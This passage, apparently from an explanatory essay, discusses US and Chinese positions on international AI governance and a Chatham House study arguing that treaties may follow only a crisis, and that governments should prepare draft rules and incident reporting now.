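The US government objects to global control in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. But a day earlier, Trump had offered to lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with AI. The administration seems willing to cooperate on particular dangers when it can lead or deal directly with another power. Sedensky reports that Trump has also rejected calls to slow AI development, on the grounds that China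 could catch up.

China says more in favor of cooperation. The state newspaper Global Times quotes Chinese experts who argue that nobody can escape AI's risks by winning a race (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Such statements commit Beijing to little, and its willingness to admit inspectors would be a better test of its intentions.

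Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the British think tank Chatham House, doubt that either country would. They think the United States sees no reason to limit its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept outsiders examining confidential weights and training methods. They argue that better summits won't change this, and that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too damaging.

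Their examples are uneven. Chernobyl quickly led to international rules, and the 2008 financial crisis led to new standards for banks. But they say WannaCry mainly strengthened national cyber authorities. They present COVID-19 as a warning, and the Pandemic Agreement that followed it still binds no country. A crisis can make governments want an agreement, but they still have to settle who should pay for it and who gets the benefits.

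Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare now. They recommend draft treaties that states could adopt quickly, agreed limits on unacceptable risks, and legal powers for AI safety institutes to act in an emergency. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has also called for international "red lines" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Drafting rules early would give experts time to find mistakes, whereas a treaty that frightened governments wrote in a few weeks could be too strict, too weak or aimed at the last disaster. In the meantime, a network for reporting incidents would give negotiators better evidence of what had gone wrong.
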